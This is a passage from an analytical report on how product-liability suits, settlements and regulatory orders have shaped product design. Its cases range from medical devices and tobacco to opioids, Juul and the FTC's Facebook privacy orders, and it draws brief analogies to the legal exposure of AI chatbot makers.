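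While a company faced litigation over its products in one category, such as a type of hip implant, it became about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device in that category. The chance of at least one application in a typical year fell from 37% without litigation to roughly 22%. The drop was about half as large for rivals that sold the same type of device but had not been sued. Neither group cut back in other categories.

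The estimated slowdown was similar whether courts had sided with the company or the patients, and nearly all the litigation ended in a settlement. Applications recovered around the second year after the litigation ended.

Companies filed at least as many patents as usual while they were being sued, and possibly more. A larger share of those patents mentioned safety or a problem to be fixed, but the share returned to its earlier level after the suits ended. They seem to have kept inventing while holding back finished products.

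Galasso and Luo also found signs that the devices launched during and after litigation were safer. These devices had fewer reported deaths and injuries, both in number and as a share of all reported problems. But the FDA data do not show how many patients received each device, so some of the drop may reflect lower use.

Dangerous devices may both attract lawsuits and discourage new launches, so a drop in launches after lawsuits does not prove that the lawsuits caused it. To help separate these explanations, Galasso and Luo used an FDA policy that let some manufacturers file injury and malfunction reports in bulk between 1999 and 2019. The reports went into a database that the public could not see, which received 5.8 million of them. Public reports made mass litigation more likely, but hidden reports did not. Plaintiffs' lawyers search the public database for cases, so a device with hidden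 problems was less likely to end up in court.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that state-law claims generally cannot challenge features of a device that the FDA approved under its strictest review, because federal law displaces state law (federal pre-emption). Most devices go through a lighter review that gives no such protection. After the ruling, litigation over the strictly reviewed devices fell relative to litigation over risky devices that had the lighter review.

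When Galasso and Luo used these differences to isolate the effect of litigation, they found a larger fall in new devices than in their simple comparison. Their results also show that regulators partly determine the amount of litigation, by publishing or hiding injury reports and by approving designs in advance. No federal agency approves general-purpose chatbots before release, so their makers cannot use the defence that approval gives device manufacturers.

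Studies of liability risk before any lawsuit suggest the opposite effect. In earlier work, Galasso and Luo found that medical device patents declined in states that reduced doctors' liability, relative to other states. Doctors who worry less about lawsuits may have less reason to buy equipment that reduces risk. These findings and Viscusi and Moore's suggest that moderate fear of liability encourages safety research, but that a lawsuit already under way delays the products that would use that research.

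Fear of liability can also deter companies that only supply a product's maker. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines a surge in liability risk for suppliers of the plastics used in medical implants, which began after a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt and patients sued its supplier, DuPont. Large suppliers withdrew from the market, and innovation in implants fell sharply. The suppliers earned little from implants compared with what they might have had to pay. A developer that sells access to its model to thousands of small apps could face the same imbalance.

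### When a better design becomes evidence

Litigation may have caused the pause in new devices. Applications stayed low for as long as the litigation lasted, whether three years or ten, and people in the industry told Galasso and Luo that companies worry that a redesign could be used against them in court.

Decades ago, car engineers complained that lawsuits could delay safety improvements. In *The Effects of Product Liability on Automotive Engineering Practice*, Castaing, who ran vehicle engineering at Chrysler, imagined an engineer who writes a proposal for cheaper antilock brakes that pulse 20 times a second instead of five. Her company would want to build them, but a lawyer suing over its existing brakes could show the proposal to a jury as proof that the company knew those brakes were inadequate. Castaing believed that manufacturers sometimes delayed improvements for this reason, but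 he had an obvious interest in the argument and gave no count of delayed designs.

Babcock (1994), in *Approaches to Product Liability Risk in the U.S. Automotive Industry*, added that engineers can learn very little from verdicts. Babcock, a lawyer at General Motors, described six imaginary trials over the same model's fuel tank. Some plaintiffs say that the tank belonged on the left, others on the right, others on either side. Three juries find for the plaintiffs and three for the company, and none gives its reasons, so an engineer cannot get a design rule from the verdicts. Babcock thought that federal safety standards influenced design far more, because engineers can read them before they start work. The executives whom Eads and Reuter interviewed ranked liability above regulation, but they too found the signals from liability unclear.

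Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence addresses part of the engineers' complaint. If, after an injury, a company takes a step that would have made the injury less likely, the plaintiff cannot use that step to prove negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning. The rule is meant to let companies fix problems without giving plaintiffs evidence against them. When Castaing and Babcock were writing, federal courts disagreed about whether the rule covered strict liability claims. A 1997 amendment made clear that it does.

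Suppose a chatbot from Perch, the invented company, encourages a user to harm himself in February, and in March Perch adds a filter that would have blocked the reply. If he sues in federal court, his lawyers cannot present the filter as proof that the old design was defective. The protection has several gaps, though:

- **Feasibility.** If Perch tells the jury that no such filter was possible, the lawyers can use the March filter to show that it was. Perch can avoid this by conceding the point, but it then gives up a defence.
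- **Timing.** Suppose Perch adds the filter only to its paid version, and a user of the free version comes to harm in May. The filter now predates the injury, so the rule does not apply.
- **Documents.** The rule covers steps that a company actually took. It would not keep out a January memo proposing the filter, just as it would not protect Castaing's engineer.
- **State courts.** Each state has its own version. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court allowed evidence of a later design change in a strict liability case.

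The California court doubted that the engineers' fear would affect a mass producer. A company that keeps selling a dangerous design risks many more lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and the court thought these risks would outweigh the harm from one piece of evidence. That reasoning fits the redesign condition, since a fix reduces all future payments while the evidence affects only claims over past injuries. It works less well when thousands of past claims are pending, as they were in the device litigation. Some families have sued OpenAI in California's state courts, where they could use a safety feature added after a death as evidence.

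### Anaesthesia, table saws, weedkiller and baby powder

Statistics describe the average effect, but lawsuits have affected individual products very differently. Four well-known examples differ in who paid, whether a safer design was available and how strong the scientific evidence was.

In the early 1980s, American anaesthetists made up roughly 3% of insured doctors but accounted for about 11% of the money paid for patient injuries, and their malpractice premiums had risen sharply. In 1982 a television documentary warned that thousands of patients were dying or suffering brain damage under anaesthesia. Hospitals affiliated with Harvard adopted minimum monitoring standards in the mid-1980s after reviewing their own malpractice claims. The American Society of Anesthesiologists issued national standards in 1986 and later required pulse oximeters, which clip to a finger and measure oxygen in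 the blood. These count as design changes because they altered how anaesthetists provided the service. Leaders of the specialty cited both patient safety and insurance costs as reasons.

Researchers still dispute how much the monitoring achieved. The Institute of Medicine's widely quoted 1999 estimate was that anaesthesia deaths had fallen from two in 10,000 to about one in 200,000 or fewer. *Anesthesia Safety: Model or Myth?* (Lagasse, 2002) put the rate at about one in 13,000. *Randomized Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry in 20,802 Patients* (Moller et al., 1993) found that oximeters revealed many more cases of low oxygen but did not reduce deaths or complications. Anaesthesia deaths are so rare that even a trial of this size could miss a real benefit. The reform happened anyway, partly because the whole specialty paid for its accidents through premiums and could buy the monitors straight away.

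Most table saw makers did not adopt a safer design that had clear evidence behind it. Stephen Gass invented SawStop, a brake that senses the electrical properties of skin and stops the blade within a few thousandths of a second. A finger that would have been severed usually gets a nick. Gass offered it to the major manufacturers in the early 2000s, and they turned it down. Carlos Osorio badly injured his hand on a Ryobi saw in 2005 and argued that the saw was defective because it lacked such a brake. A Boston jury awarded him $1.5 million in 2010, and an appeals court upheld the verdict the next year.

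Ryobi and its competitors kept selling inexpensive saws without the brake. Manufacturers cited its cost and weight, false triggers and the price of a licence. Patents made change harder. When Bosch developed its own system, SawStop accused it of infringement, and in 2017 the International Trade Commission barred imports of the Bosch saw. The Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that blade contact sent about 30,000 Americans to emergency rooms in 2015. It proposed a rule that would in effect have required the technology, but did not finish it. One $1.5 million award was small compared with the cost of redesigning a range of cheap saws, and other juries sided with the manufacturers.

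Bayer, which bought the weedkiller maker Monsanto in 2018, changed Roundup after users sued. They blamed its active ingredient, glyphosate, for a cancer called non-Hodgkin lymphoma. Three California juries awarded $289 million, $80 million and just over $2 billion in 2018 and 2019, though judges later cut all three. In 2020 Bayer agreed to pay up to $10.9 billion, mostly to settle existing claims. The next year it announced that it would replace glyphosate in its American lawn and garden products from 2023 but keep selling it to farmers.

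Bayer was unusually explicit that it was replacing the ingredient in its products for home gardeners "exclusively to manage litigation risk and not because of any safety concerns". It also said that home gardeners had brought more than 90% of recent claims, so the change would prevent most future suits.

The evidence that glyphosate causes cancer is mixed. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic, a judgment about whether it can cause cancer, not about a gardener's actual risk. The US Environmental Protection Agency considers it unlikely to cause cancer in people. *Glyphosate Use and Cancer Incidence in the Agricultural Health Study* (Andreotti et al., 2018) followed about 54,000 licensed pesticide users and found no significant link with lymphoma. Some of the replacement formulas contain diquat, which is considerably more poisonous than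 glyphosate if swallowed and is no longer approved in the European Union. The lawsuits led Bayer to remove glyphosate, but nobody showed that the new products were safer overall.

Johnson & Johnson gave a different explanation for dropping talc from its baby powder. Plaintiffs said the talc contained asbestos and had caused ovarian cancer or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and other organs. In 2018 a Missouri jury awarded $4.69 billion to 22 women and their families, which an appeals court later reduced to about $2.1 billion. In May 2020 the company said it would stop selling talc powder in the United States and Canada, and in 2022 it announced it would switch to cornstarch worldwide. It said demand had fallen because of changing habits, misinformation about safety and constant advertising by lawyers. It continued to insist that its talc was safe and free of asbestos.

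By that account customers caused the change, but the lawsuits had helped drive them away. Asbestos causes both cancers, so the dispute there is whether the powder contained it. In 2019 the FDA reported a trace of asbestos in one bottle, and the company recalled that batch but disputed the result. The evidence that talc itself causes cancer is weaker. *Association of Powder Use in the Genital Area With Risk of Ovarian Cancer* (O'Brien et al., 2020) pooled data on about 250,000 women and found no statistically significant link overall. The World Health Organization's cancer agency nevertheless classified talc as probably carcinogenic in 2024.

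It was easy for Johnson & Johnson to replace talc with cornstarch in its baby powder, because it had sold a cornstarch version since 1980 and the talc version brought in only about 0.5% of its American consumer health sales. Tens of thousands of people kept pursuing claims over the talc version after the switch.

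## Conduct terms in tobacco, opioid, gun, vaping and vehicle cases

Bayer and Johnson & Johnson changed their products voluntarily, and either company could change them back. A conduct term removes that freedom for as long as someone enforces it. Since the 1980s, American governments have negotiated such terms with several industries, and some have been in force long enough for researchers to compare injuries, sales or smoking before and after they took effect.

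### Cigarettes became dearer but stayed the same

In November 1998 the four largest American cigarette makers settled with 46 states that had sued to recover the cost of treating smokers. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years and to permanent limits on their marketing, but no term required them to change the cigarette itself. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's summary lists bans on targeting young people and using cartoon characters, and a limit of one brand-name sponsorship a year. The companies also gave up billboards, advertising on public transport and branded merchandise, according to *Master Settlement Agreement*, a page from Truth Initiative, an anti-smoking group that the settlement created.

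The payments have no end date. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement* explains that they rise with inflation, by at least 3% a year, and shrink when the big companies' sales fall below their 1997 level. Each company's share also depends on how many cigarettes it currently sells. Because the payment grows with every pack sold, it works like a tax on sales rather than a fixed sum for past harm, and companies pass it on to customers as they would a tax.

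The cigarette makers raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack as soon as they settled, when a pack cost about $2.20 in shops. Economists usually estimate that a 10% price rise cuts cigarette consumption by about 4%, so this increase should cut it by about 8%. Americans smoked roughly 465 billion cigarettes in 1998 and 435 billion in 1999, a fall of about 6%, which was twice the previous year's.

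Teenagers, who have less money, cut back more. The share of high school students who had smoked in the past month fell from 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003. The settlement can't explain all of that decline, since states were raising cigarette taxes and banning smoking indoors in the same years. But the settlement also paid for a national advertising campaign aimed at teenagers. *Evidence of a Dose-Response Relationship Between "truth" Antismoking Ads and Youth Smoking Prevalence* (Farrelly et al., 2005) attributes about 22% of the decline in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002 to that campaign.

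The companies shifted their marketing money, mostly to discounts that offset part of the price rise. Their spending on advertising and promotion rose from $6.7 billion in 1998 to $15.1 billion in 2003.

The formula gave them no reason to redesign the cigarette, because they would have owed the same payment per pack for a less addictive or less poisonous one. Changes to the product came from legislation. In 2004 New York began requiring cigarettes that go out when left unattended, and other states followed. In 2009 Congress banned every flavour except menthol.

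Rivals that stayed out of the settlement could have undercut the companies that signed. The settlement therefore pushed states to pass a companion statute, which makes non-signers set money aside for each cigarette they sell. Heidi Heitkamp, then North Dakota's attorney general, warned at a legislative hearing that a state without the statute could lose its entire payment (North Dakota Legislature, 1999). About 40 more companies later signed, according to Truth Initiative.

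State attorneys general enforce the marketing limits, some of them forcefully. California sued R.J. Reynolds over magazine advertisements that reached many teenagers, and a judge fined the company $20 million in 2002. An appeals court agreed that the company had broken its promise but sent the fine back to be reconsidered, and the two sides settled for a slightly smaller amount.

The payments also gave states a stake in the industry's financial health. In 2003 an Illinois judge required Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before appealing a verdict over "light" cigarettes. The company warned that it might miss its next settlement payment, and dozens of states asked the court to lower the bond.

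### Eleven years to publish a correction

The federal government sued the cigarette makers in 1999 under a racketeering statute aimed at organised crime, seeking $280 billion of their past profits. An appeals court rejected that demand in 2005 because the statute lets judges prevent future violations but not take past profits.

That left only conduct terms. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking. She ordered them to stop using words such as "light" and "low tar" and to publish statements correcting what they had said about disease, addiction and second-hand smoke.

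The companies then fought over the wording, partly on First Amendment grounds. The statements appeared in newspapers and on television in November 2017. By then the share of American adults who smoked had fallen from 21% to 14%. *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* (Chido-Amajuoyi et al., 2019) found that about 40% of adults recalled seeing a statement in 2018. Shops did not display the statements until 2023, after another negotiation.

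The court's ban on words such as "light" had little effect of its own, because Congress had already banned them starting in June 2010, the month the Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal. Philip Morris renamed Marlboro Lights as Marlboro Gold and sold the same cigarette in a similar pack.

### All-terrain vehicles before and after the decree

An all-terrain vehicle (ATV) is an off-road machine that the rider straddles like a motorcycle. Rodgers and Adler (2001), in *Risk Factors for All-Terrain Vehicle Injuries*, report that American emergency departments treated about 32,000 ATV injuries in 1983 and 106,000 in 1985. The Justice Department sued on behalf of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, and in April 1988 a judge approved a ten-year settlement with Honda, Yamaha, Suzuki and Kawasaki.

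The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Consent Decree* (1988) required companies to stop selling three-wheeled ATVs and offer to take back unsold ones from dealers. They also had to put warning labels on every machine, and the decree specified the labels' colours, position and letter height. Its terms on children were much vaguer. The companies had to say that only people aged 16 or over should ride machines with engines above 90 cubic centimetres, but they promised only "best efforts" to stop sales for younger riders. Dealers were independent businesses, and the decree did not bind them directly.

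The injury rate then fell steeply. CPSC's *All-Terrain Vehicle Exposure, Injury, Death, and Risk Studies* (1998) reports 5.4 injuries per 100 ATVs in use in 1985, 2.5 in 1989 and 1.5 in 1997.

The withdrawal of three-wheelers explains a good part of the drop in the injury rate. Rodgers and Adler, who both worked for the commission, compared injured drivers with uninjured ones and found that the risk of injury was about 3.1 times as high on a three-wheeler as on other ATVs, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 6.4. Three-wheelers made up 76% of the ATVs in use in 1985 and 21.5% in 1997. That shift alone would have cut the injury rate by about 44%, but the rate fell by about 72%.

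The timing is harder to explain by the decree. In 1989 three-wheelers were still 54% of the ATVs in use, so the shift away from them should have cut the injury rate by only about 18%, but the rate had already fallen by more than half. Fewer riders were children or complete beginners by then, which may reflect the bad publicity as well as the decree. In *Product Liability Suits*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader credits injury suits with exposing the danger and pushing a reluctant agency to act. He also writes, incorrectly, that the agency banned children from riding ATVs.

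Some of the ATV terms reached few riders. The companies offered free training to buyers of new machines, but half the ATVs in use in 1997 were second-hand, and only 11% of drivers had taken an organised course. According to CPSC, 95% of the children hurt that year were driving a machine too large for their age. The numbers of injured children and injured adults both halved between 1985 and 1997, so children's share of the injuries stayed just under half. The companies also never had to buy back three-wheelers. The Sun Journal, a Maine newspaper, counted at least 821 deaths on three-wheelers since 1989.

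When the ATV decree expired in April 1998, the companies agreed to voluntary plans that kept most of its terms. Injuries still rose, from about 54,500 in 1997 to 81,800 in 1999 and 134,900 in 2008. Sales growth, rather than the end of the decree, accounts for much of the increase. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, found that the number of ATVs nearly tripled in roughly the same decade. The risk of death per four-wheeled ATV fell by 21% between 1999 and 2005. However, injuries grew very quickly in the first two years.

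The voluntary plans did not cover new importers, which sold cheap ATVs without making the same promises. In 2008 Congress required every seller to file a safety plan and banned new three-wheelers until the commission wrote a standard for them. The three-wheeler ban had first been part of the decree, and then a voluntary promise after the decree ended.

### Smith & Wesson signs alone

By early 2000 more than two dozen American cities and counties were suing gun makers over the cost of gun violence. Smith & Wesson, the country's largest handgun maker, faced about 30 of the suits. In March it signed an agreement with the Clinton administration, two states and a number of cities, which promised to drop their cases. The federal housing department, which led the talks, announced that the company would make "major changes" to how it designed and sold guns (HUD, 2000).

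Unlike the tobacco settlement, this one reached deep into the product. HUD's *Agreement Between Smith & Wesson and the Departments of the Treasury* lists these design terms, among others:

- a lock built into every gun within 24 months;
- pistols that show whether they are loaded, within 12 months;
- handguns that a child under six could not readily fire, within 12 months;
- "smart gun" technology, which lets only authorised people fire the weapon, in all new models within 36 months.

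The drafters knew that Smith & Wesson could lose business to gun makers that had promised nothing. The company therefore had to put smart-gun technology in every gun, including old models, only if the eight largest manufacturers agreed to do the same. It would also match stricter deals that its rivals signed if the companies involved, including Smith & Wesson, made at least half of American handgun sales. Meta's 2026 terms over Instagram and Facebook also include a clause tied to its rivals.

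Rival manufacturers never signed the agreement. Hausman, writing in the trade magazine *Small Arms Review*, reports that Ruger, Beretta and Glock rejected the terms, even though 28 cities and counties offered to favour cooperating manufacturers when they bought police weapons. One of Beretta's objections, published by the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA (2000), was that any government could sign the agreement and then sue to enforce it, so a company could face hundreds of lawsuits instead of a handful.

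Gun owners boycotted Smith & Wesson for signing the agreement. The Smoking Gun's *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*, an account on a gun-control website, says that sales fell by nearly 40% in the following year. The chief executive lost his job, and in 2001 the British owner sold the company for $15 million, after paying more than $100 million for it in 1987. In terms of the redesign condition, the boycott made the redesign extremely expensive, while only about half of the cities' suits ended.

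The agreement was meant to be enforceable as both a court order and a contract, with a five-member commission to oversee it. Nobody enforced it, and George W. Bush's administration abandoned it after he took office in January 2001. Andrew Cuomo, the housing secretary who negotiated it, later recalled that other manufacturers had decided to wait for a Bush victory and the legal immunity they expected to follow. In 2005 Congress shielded gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their weapons.

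It's also unclear how much would have changed if the deal had survived. The Violence Policy Center's *Smith & Wesson "Clarification" of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* (2000) describes the company's annotated copy of the deal, which shows that much of it restated existing practice. Smith & Wesson already supplied trigger locks, and the handguns it was then making already met the size and quality standards. Dealers could satisfy the rule on supervising minors by putting up a sign. The center wanted regulation and had reason to belittle the deal, but it was quoting the company.

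One of the promised features, a built-in lock, did appear. Saf-T-Hammer, which bought Smith & Wesson in 2001, made gun locks, and Smith & Wesson soon began building key-operated locks into its revolvers. Many still had them two decades later. The new owner's business probably explains the locks better than the abandoned agreement does, and Maryland had also passed a law requiring built-in locks on new handguns.

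### Opioid limits that also stopped legitimate orders

McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, the three companies that deliver most prescription drugs to American pharmacies, settled with most states over the opioid crisis in 2021 and 2022. They agreed to pay up to $21 billion and to follow ten years of rules on how they ship controlled substances, the legal category for drugs prone to abuse. These rules count as a design change because they changed how the companies offered the pills, though not the pills themselves.

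*Injunctive Relief* (2022), the part of the settlement that sets out the rules, requires each distributor to calculate a limit on how much of a drug a pharmacy may buy in a given period, using the pharmacy's size, its past orders and the orders of similar pharmacies nearby. The distributor must block any order above the limit and report it to the states that want such reports. It may not warn a pharmacy that is nearing its limit, and its sales staff have no say in the limits. An independent monitor checks the system every year.

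Doctors had already cut back sharply on prescribing opioids before the limits began in July 2022. American pharmacies filled about 255 million opioid prescriptions in 2012 and about 142 million in 2020, so it is difficult to tell how much further the limits reduced prescribing. By 2022, illegally made fentanyl was causing the large majority of opioid deaths, so the limits also came too late to affect most overdoses.

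The effect on pharmacies is easier to see. AmerisourceBergen told its customers to expect more flagged orders and said it would automatically cancel and report each one. The Partnership to End Addiction, summarising *New York Times* reporting, says distributors cancelled tens of thousands of orders, and that the patients affected included people in hospice care and students who took Adderall for attention disorders. Fortune (2023) explains that an order can count as suspicious just because it takes the pharmacy over its limit.

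The limits have also obstructed addiction treatment. Buprenorphine reduces cravings and withdrawal and carries little risk of overdose, but it is a controlled substance, so distributors limit it too. For *Addressing wholesale distributor barriers to buprenorphine access*, Varisco, Thornton and colleagues (2025) held discussions with 46 pharmacists in Texas, California and West Virginia. One described a pharmacy beside a treatment centre that ran out with two weeks left in the period. Others rationed supplies and put pain patients ahead of people with addiction. The settlement calls for distributors to set limits by drug family, but some pharmacists said that exceeding the limit on one drug had cut off their supply of all controlled substances.

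The sample is small, and the pharmacists could only guess at the limits. *Pharmacy Barriers to Receiving Buprenorphine Among Patients Undergoing Telemedicine Addiction Treatment* found that 27.5% of surveyed patients reported trouble filling a prescription. Some pharmacies had refused to stock buprenorphine long before the settlement, so the settlement cannot explain all of these problems. The Drug Enforcement Administration has said that federal law neither sets nor requires numerical limits, according to a letter published by the California State Board of Pharmacy (2025).

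Under the settlement, a distributor that ships too much risks a breach, while one that follows the rules in good faith is legally presumed to be acting reasonably, even if its limits leave patients without medicine. An order that addresses only oversupply gives a company no reason to avoid refusing too often.

### Juul removed its flavours before it settled

Juul sold a small e-cigarette with sweet-flavoured nicotine pods, and by 2018 it dominated the American market. That year 21% of high school students said they had vaped in the past month, up from 12% a year earlier. Private plaintiffs began suing the company in 2018, and in May 2019 North Carolina became the first state to do so.

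Juul made its main product changes well before the settlements. Under pressure from the FDA, it stopped supplying most flavours to shops in November 2018 and closed its Facebook and Instagram accounts. It ended online sales of its fruit and dessert flavours in October 2019 and dropped mint in November. In early 2020 the FDA barred all manufacturers from selling cartridges in flavours other than tobacco and menthol. Juul faced pressure from the FDA, Congress and the press as well as from the lawsuits.

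North Carolina settled with Juul for $40 million in June 2021. Juul agreed to pay more than 30 states about $440 million in September 2022, and another six states and the District of Columbia $462 million in April 2023. The terms mostly restricted how Juul marketed and sold its products. Juul could not use people under 35 in its advertisements, give away samples or pay for product placement. It had to limit how much one customer could buy and send undercover shoppers to check whether shops asked for identification. The terms did not require Juul to reduce the nicotine strength of its pods. Its strongest American pods held about 59 milligrams of nicotine per millilitre, while it sold weaker ones in Europe, where the law sets a limit of 20.

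Vaping among high school students fell from a peak of 27.5% in 2019 to 10% by 2023. Most of the fall came before the big state settlements, and pandemic school closures probably contributed to it. Many of the teenagers who kept vaping changed brands. The FDA's 2020 flavour policy left out disposable e-cigarettes, and the share of high school vapers who used them rose from 2% in 2019 to 27% in 2020. Juul's promises did not restrict the companies that sold disposables.

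### Which terms held

It is safer to compare terms within one case, where the companies, the court and the dates are the same, than to compare cases from such different industries.

| Term | Were rivals bound? | Could anyone count compliance? | Who enforced it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cigarette billboards | Nearly all | Yes | State attorneys general | Still in force |
| No targeting of young people with cigarettes | Nearly all | Only by argument | State attorneys general | Disputes over magazine advertisements |
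| No new three-wheeled ATVs | The main makers | Yes | The court, until 1998 | Now in a statute |
| "Best efforts" to stop ATV sales for children | The main makers | Hardly | The court, until 1998 | Most injured children rode oversized machines |
| Locks and smart guns | No | Yes | Nobody | Abandoned |
| Limits on opioid orders | The three largest distributors | Yes | A monitor and the states | In force until 2032 |
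| Juul's sales limits | No | Partly | The states that settled | Teenagers moved to other brands |

The two tobacco terms bound one set of companies, and the two ATV terms bound another. In each pair, the term that an outsider could check by looking held up better than the one that required a judgment about intent or effort. Smith & Wesson's promises were easy to check, but they didn't bind its rivals, and the government lost interest in enforcing them. These problems arose so close together that it is impossible to tell from this case which mattered more.

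Three-wheelers fit the pattern less well than the table suggests. Between 1998 and 2008 no court could enforce the ban, yet the main companies kept to it. They had been moving to four-wheeled models before the decree, so they gave up little by complying. Some terms may last only because the company no longer wants to do what they forbid, which makes them poor evidence that the lawsuit caused the change.

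The corrective statements on smoking that Kessler ordered took 11 years to appear, because the companies could appeal over each version of the text. This happened even though the order covered the major companies, anyone could check whether a statement had appeared, and the Justice Department kept pressing for it. The billboard ban avoided that delay because the companies had agreed to it in exchange for an end to the states' suits.

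## Consumer-protection and privacy orders against technology companies

Negotiators drafted the terms of each tobacco, gun and opioid settlement from scratch. The FTC instead uses a standard form of order, which now covers several of the largest American technology companies. Facebook's case is the most instructive because the government accused the company of violating its first order, and the two sides are still disputing the second.

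### From complaint to penalty

The FTC (2025) sets out most of the procedure in an overview of its powers. A typical privacy case runs like this:

1. Staff investigate, usually in private, and can compel the company to hand over documents and written answers.
2. If the commissioners have "reason to believe" that the company broke the law, they can issue a complaint.
3. The company can fight the complaint before the agency's in-house judge or sign a consent agreement. By signing, it gives up any appeal but does not admit liability.
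4. The FTC publishes the agreement for 30 days of public comment, then decides whether to make the order final.
5. The order usually lasts 20 years. In privacy cases the company normally has to hire an outside assessor to check its privacy program every two years.
6. If the company breaks the order, the government can sue in federal court, where a judge sets a civil penalty for each violation and can add an injunction.

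A company often pays nothing for its first offence. The law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, cited by the privacy professionals' association IAPP (2017), found that most companies accused of privacy violations paid no money. Companies also settle because the terms tend to be milder than those they would face if they lost.

Financial penalties come when a company violates an existing order. In 2019 a company could owe $42,530 for each violation, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Business takeaways from the FTC $5 billion settlement with Facebook*, a law firm's commentary. An order therefore costs a company little for past conduct but makes future harm more expensive, as long as the breach is detected.

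### Facebook's first order and its assessors

In 2011 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises, partly by making public some information that users had kept private. The company paid no money, but the order, which became final in August 2012, barred Facebook from misrepresenting how much access outsiders had to users' information and required a "reasonable" privacy program. A court later overturned the FTC's order against LabMD because its standard was similarly vague.

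At the time, an app on Facebook could collect data about both a user and the user's friends. The FTC (2019) alleges that Facebook removed a warning about this from its main privacy page four months after the order became final, though the sharing continued. In 2014 Facebook promised to end the practice but gave existing apps another year, and some apps allegedly kept their access until at least June 2018.

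About 270,000 people installed one such app, a personality quiz, but its developer obtained data on as many as 87 million profiles and sold the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. *FOIA Cases*, a page from the privacy group EPIC, dates the collection to 2014–2016, a period that Facebook's 2015 and 2017 assessments should have covered.

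The Daily Herald reports that Facebook chose its own assessor, the accounting firm PwC. PwC concluded in 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness". EPIC (2018) obtained that assessment through a public records request after the scandal broke, but heavy redactions hid what PwC had tested. William Kovacic, a former Republican FTC commissioner, told the newspaper that the country had been trying to police privacy "on the cheap".

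PwC's next review, submitted in June 2019, did find fault. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* reports that Facebook had not properly vetted new products or authorised app developers, and had no adequate process for handling privacy incidents. PwC was confirming a failure that journalists had already exposed. By then Congress had questioned Mark Zuckerberg, and the FTC had been investigating openly for more than a year.

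### The $5 billion order

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, for breaking the 2012 order. The FTC approved the settlement by three votes to two.

The new order gives the FTC a veto over the assessor, who must test the program independently instead of relying mainly on the word of management. Zuckerberg must personally certify compliance every quarter, and a false certificate can bring criminal penalties. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) also contains several terms that reach the product:

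- Facebook may not use phone numbers that people gave for account security to target advertisements.
- It must scan regularly for passwords stored in readable form.
- It must delete or anonymise most information within 120 days after a user deletes it.
- It must obtain consent before creating face templates, the numerical descriptions it uses to recognise people in photos.
- App developers must certify each year why they need each type of data, or lose access to it.

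The most ambitious term requires Facebook to assess the privacy risks before it launches or changes any product. If the risks are material, it must also write down which further safeguards it knew of and why it rejected them. Facebook may still reject the safeguards, but doing so leaves a record for regulators, much like the engineering memos that carmakers feared plaintiffs would find.

Critics quoted by The Hill said that the order created a "paper trail" without changing the business model. They had a point, since the order doesn't limit how much data Facebook gathers or bar advertising based on that data. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, said that it would have spent $5 billion on its privacy program by the end of 2023, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides With FTC In Fight With Meta Over Teens' Data*. The company's figure doesn't show whether the program improved privacy.

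### The fight over changing the order

In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaking the second order too. IAPP's *FTC moves to ban Meta from profiting off data* reports that a new assessor had found "several gaps and weaknesses" in Meta's privacy program. The FTC also said Meta had misled parents about whom children could talk to on its Messenger Kids app.

The FTC proposed rewriting the order to bar Meta from profiting from data collected from users under 18, even after they became adults, instead of asking a court for another penalty. The proposal would also have barred Meta from launching a new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program had no material gaps, according to Next TV's *FTC Proposes Banning Facebook from Monetizing Youth Data*. These terms would have changed the product far more than the $5 billion penalty did.

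None of the proposed changes to Meta's FTC order had taken effect by late 2026, because Meta disputes who may change the order. According to the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, the 2019 settlement consisted of a court order containing the $5 billion judgment and an attached FTC order containing the privacy terms. The judge kept authority over changes to the court order, and Meta says that this authority also covers the attached FTC order.

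The trial judge first ruled that he had no power to intervene, but the appeals court reversed him in May 2025 and sent Meta's challenge back to his court. In April 2026 the government told the court that Meta had negotiated knowing that the law lets the FTC modify its own orders (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026). Yuan and Swift (2026) note in *US FTC fights Meta’s fresh attempt to stop reopening* that the new terms could also stop Meta from training AI on minors' data. By mid-November Meta's lawyer was still arguing that only the court had authority (Law360, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

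A New Mexico state judge has ordered Meta to pay a much larger penalty over Cambridge Analytica. In September 2026 a jury found that 26 of 29 statements by the company and its leaders were misleading, and counted more than 43 million violations. State law allows up to $5,000 for each, so the judge calculated a penalty of more than $219 billion, then reduced it to $25 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026). Meta plans to appeal. At trial its lawyers dismissed the evidence as outdated, ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026) reports.

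The penalty is for past statements, so it is part of the sum S, which drops out of the redesign condition. It could still affect Meta's choices if it led the company to expect other states to win similar sums for current practices. One analyst told The Straits Times that the ruling was costly but unlikely to affect the value of a company worth nearly $2 trillion.

### Children's accounts on TikTok and YouTube

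Congress has set penalties for some first offences, including breaches of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), which requires online services to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from children under 13.

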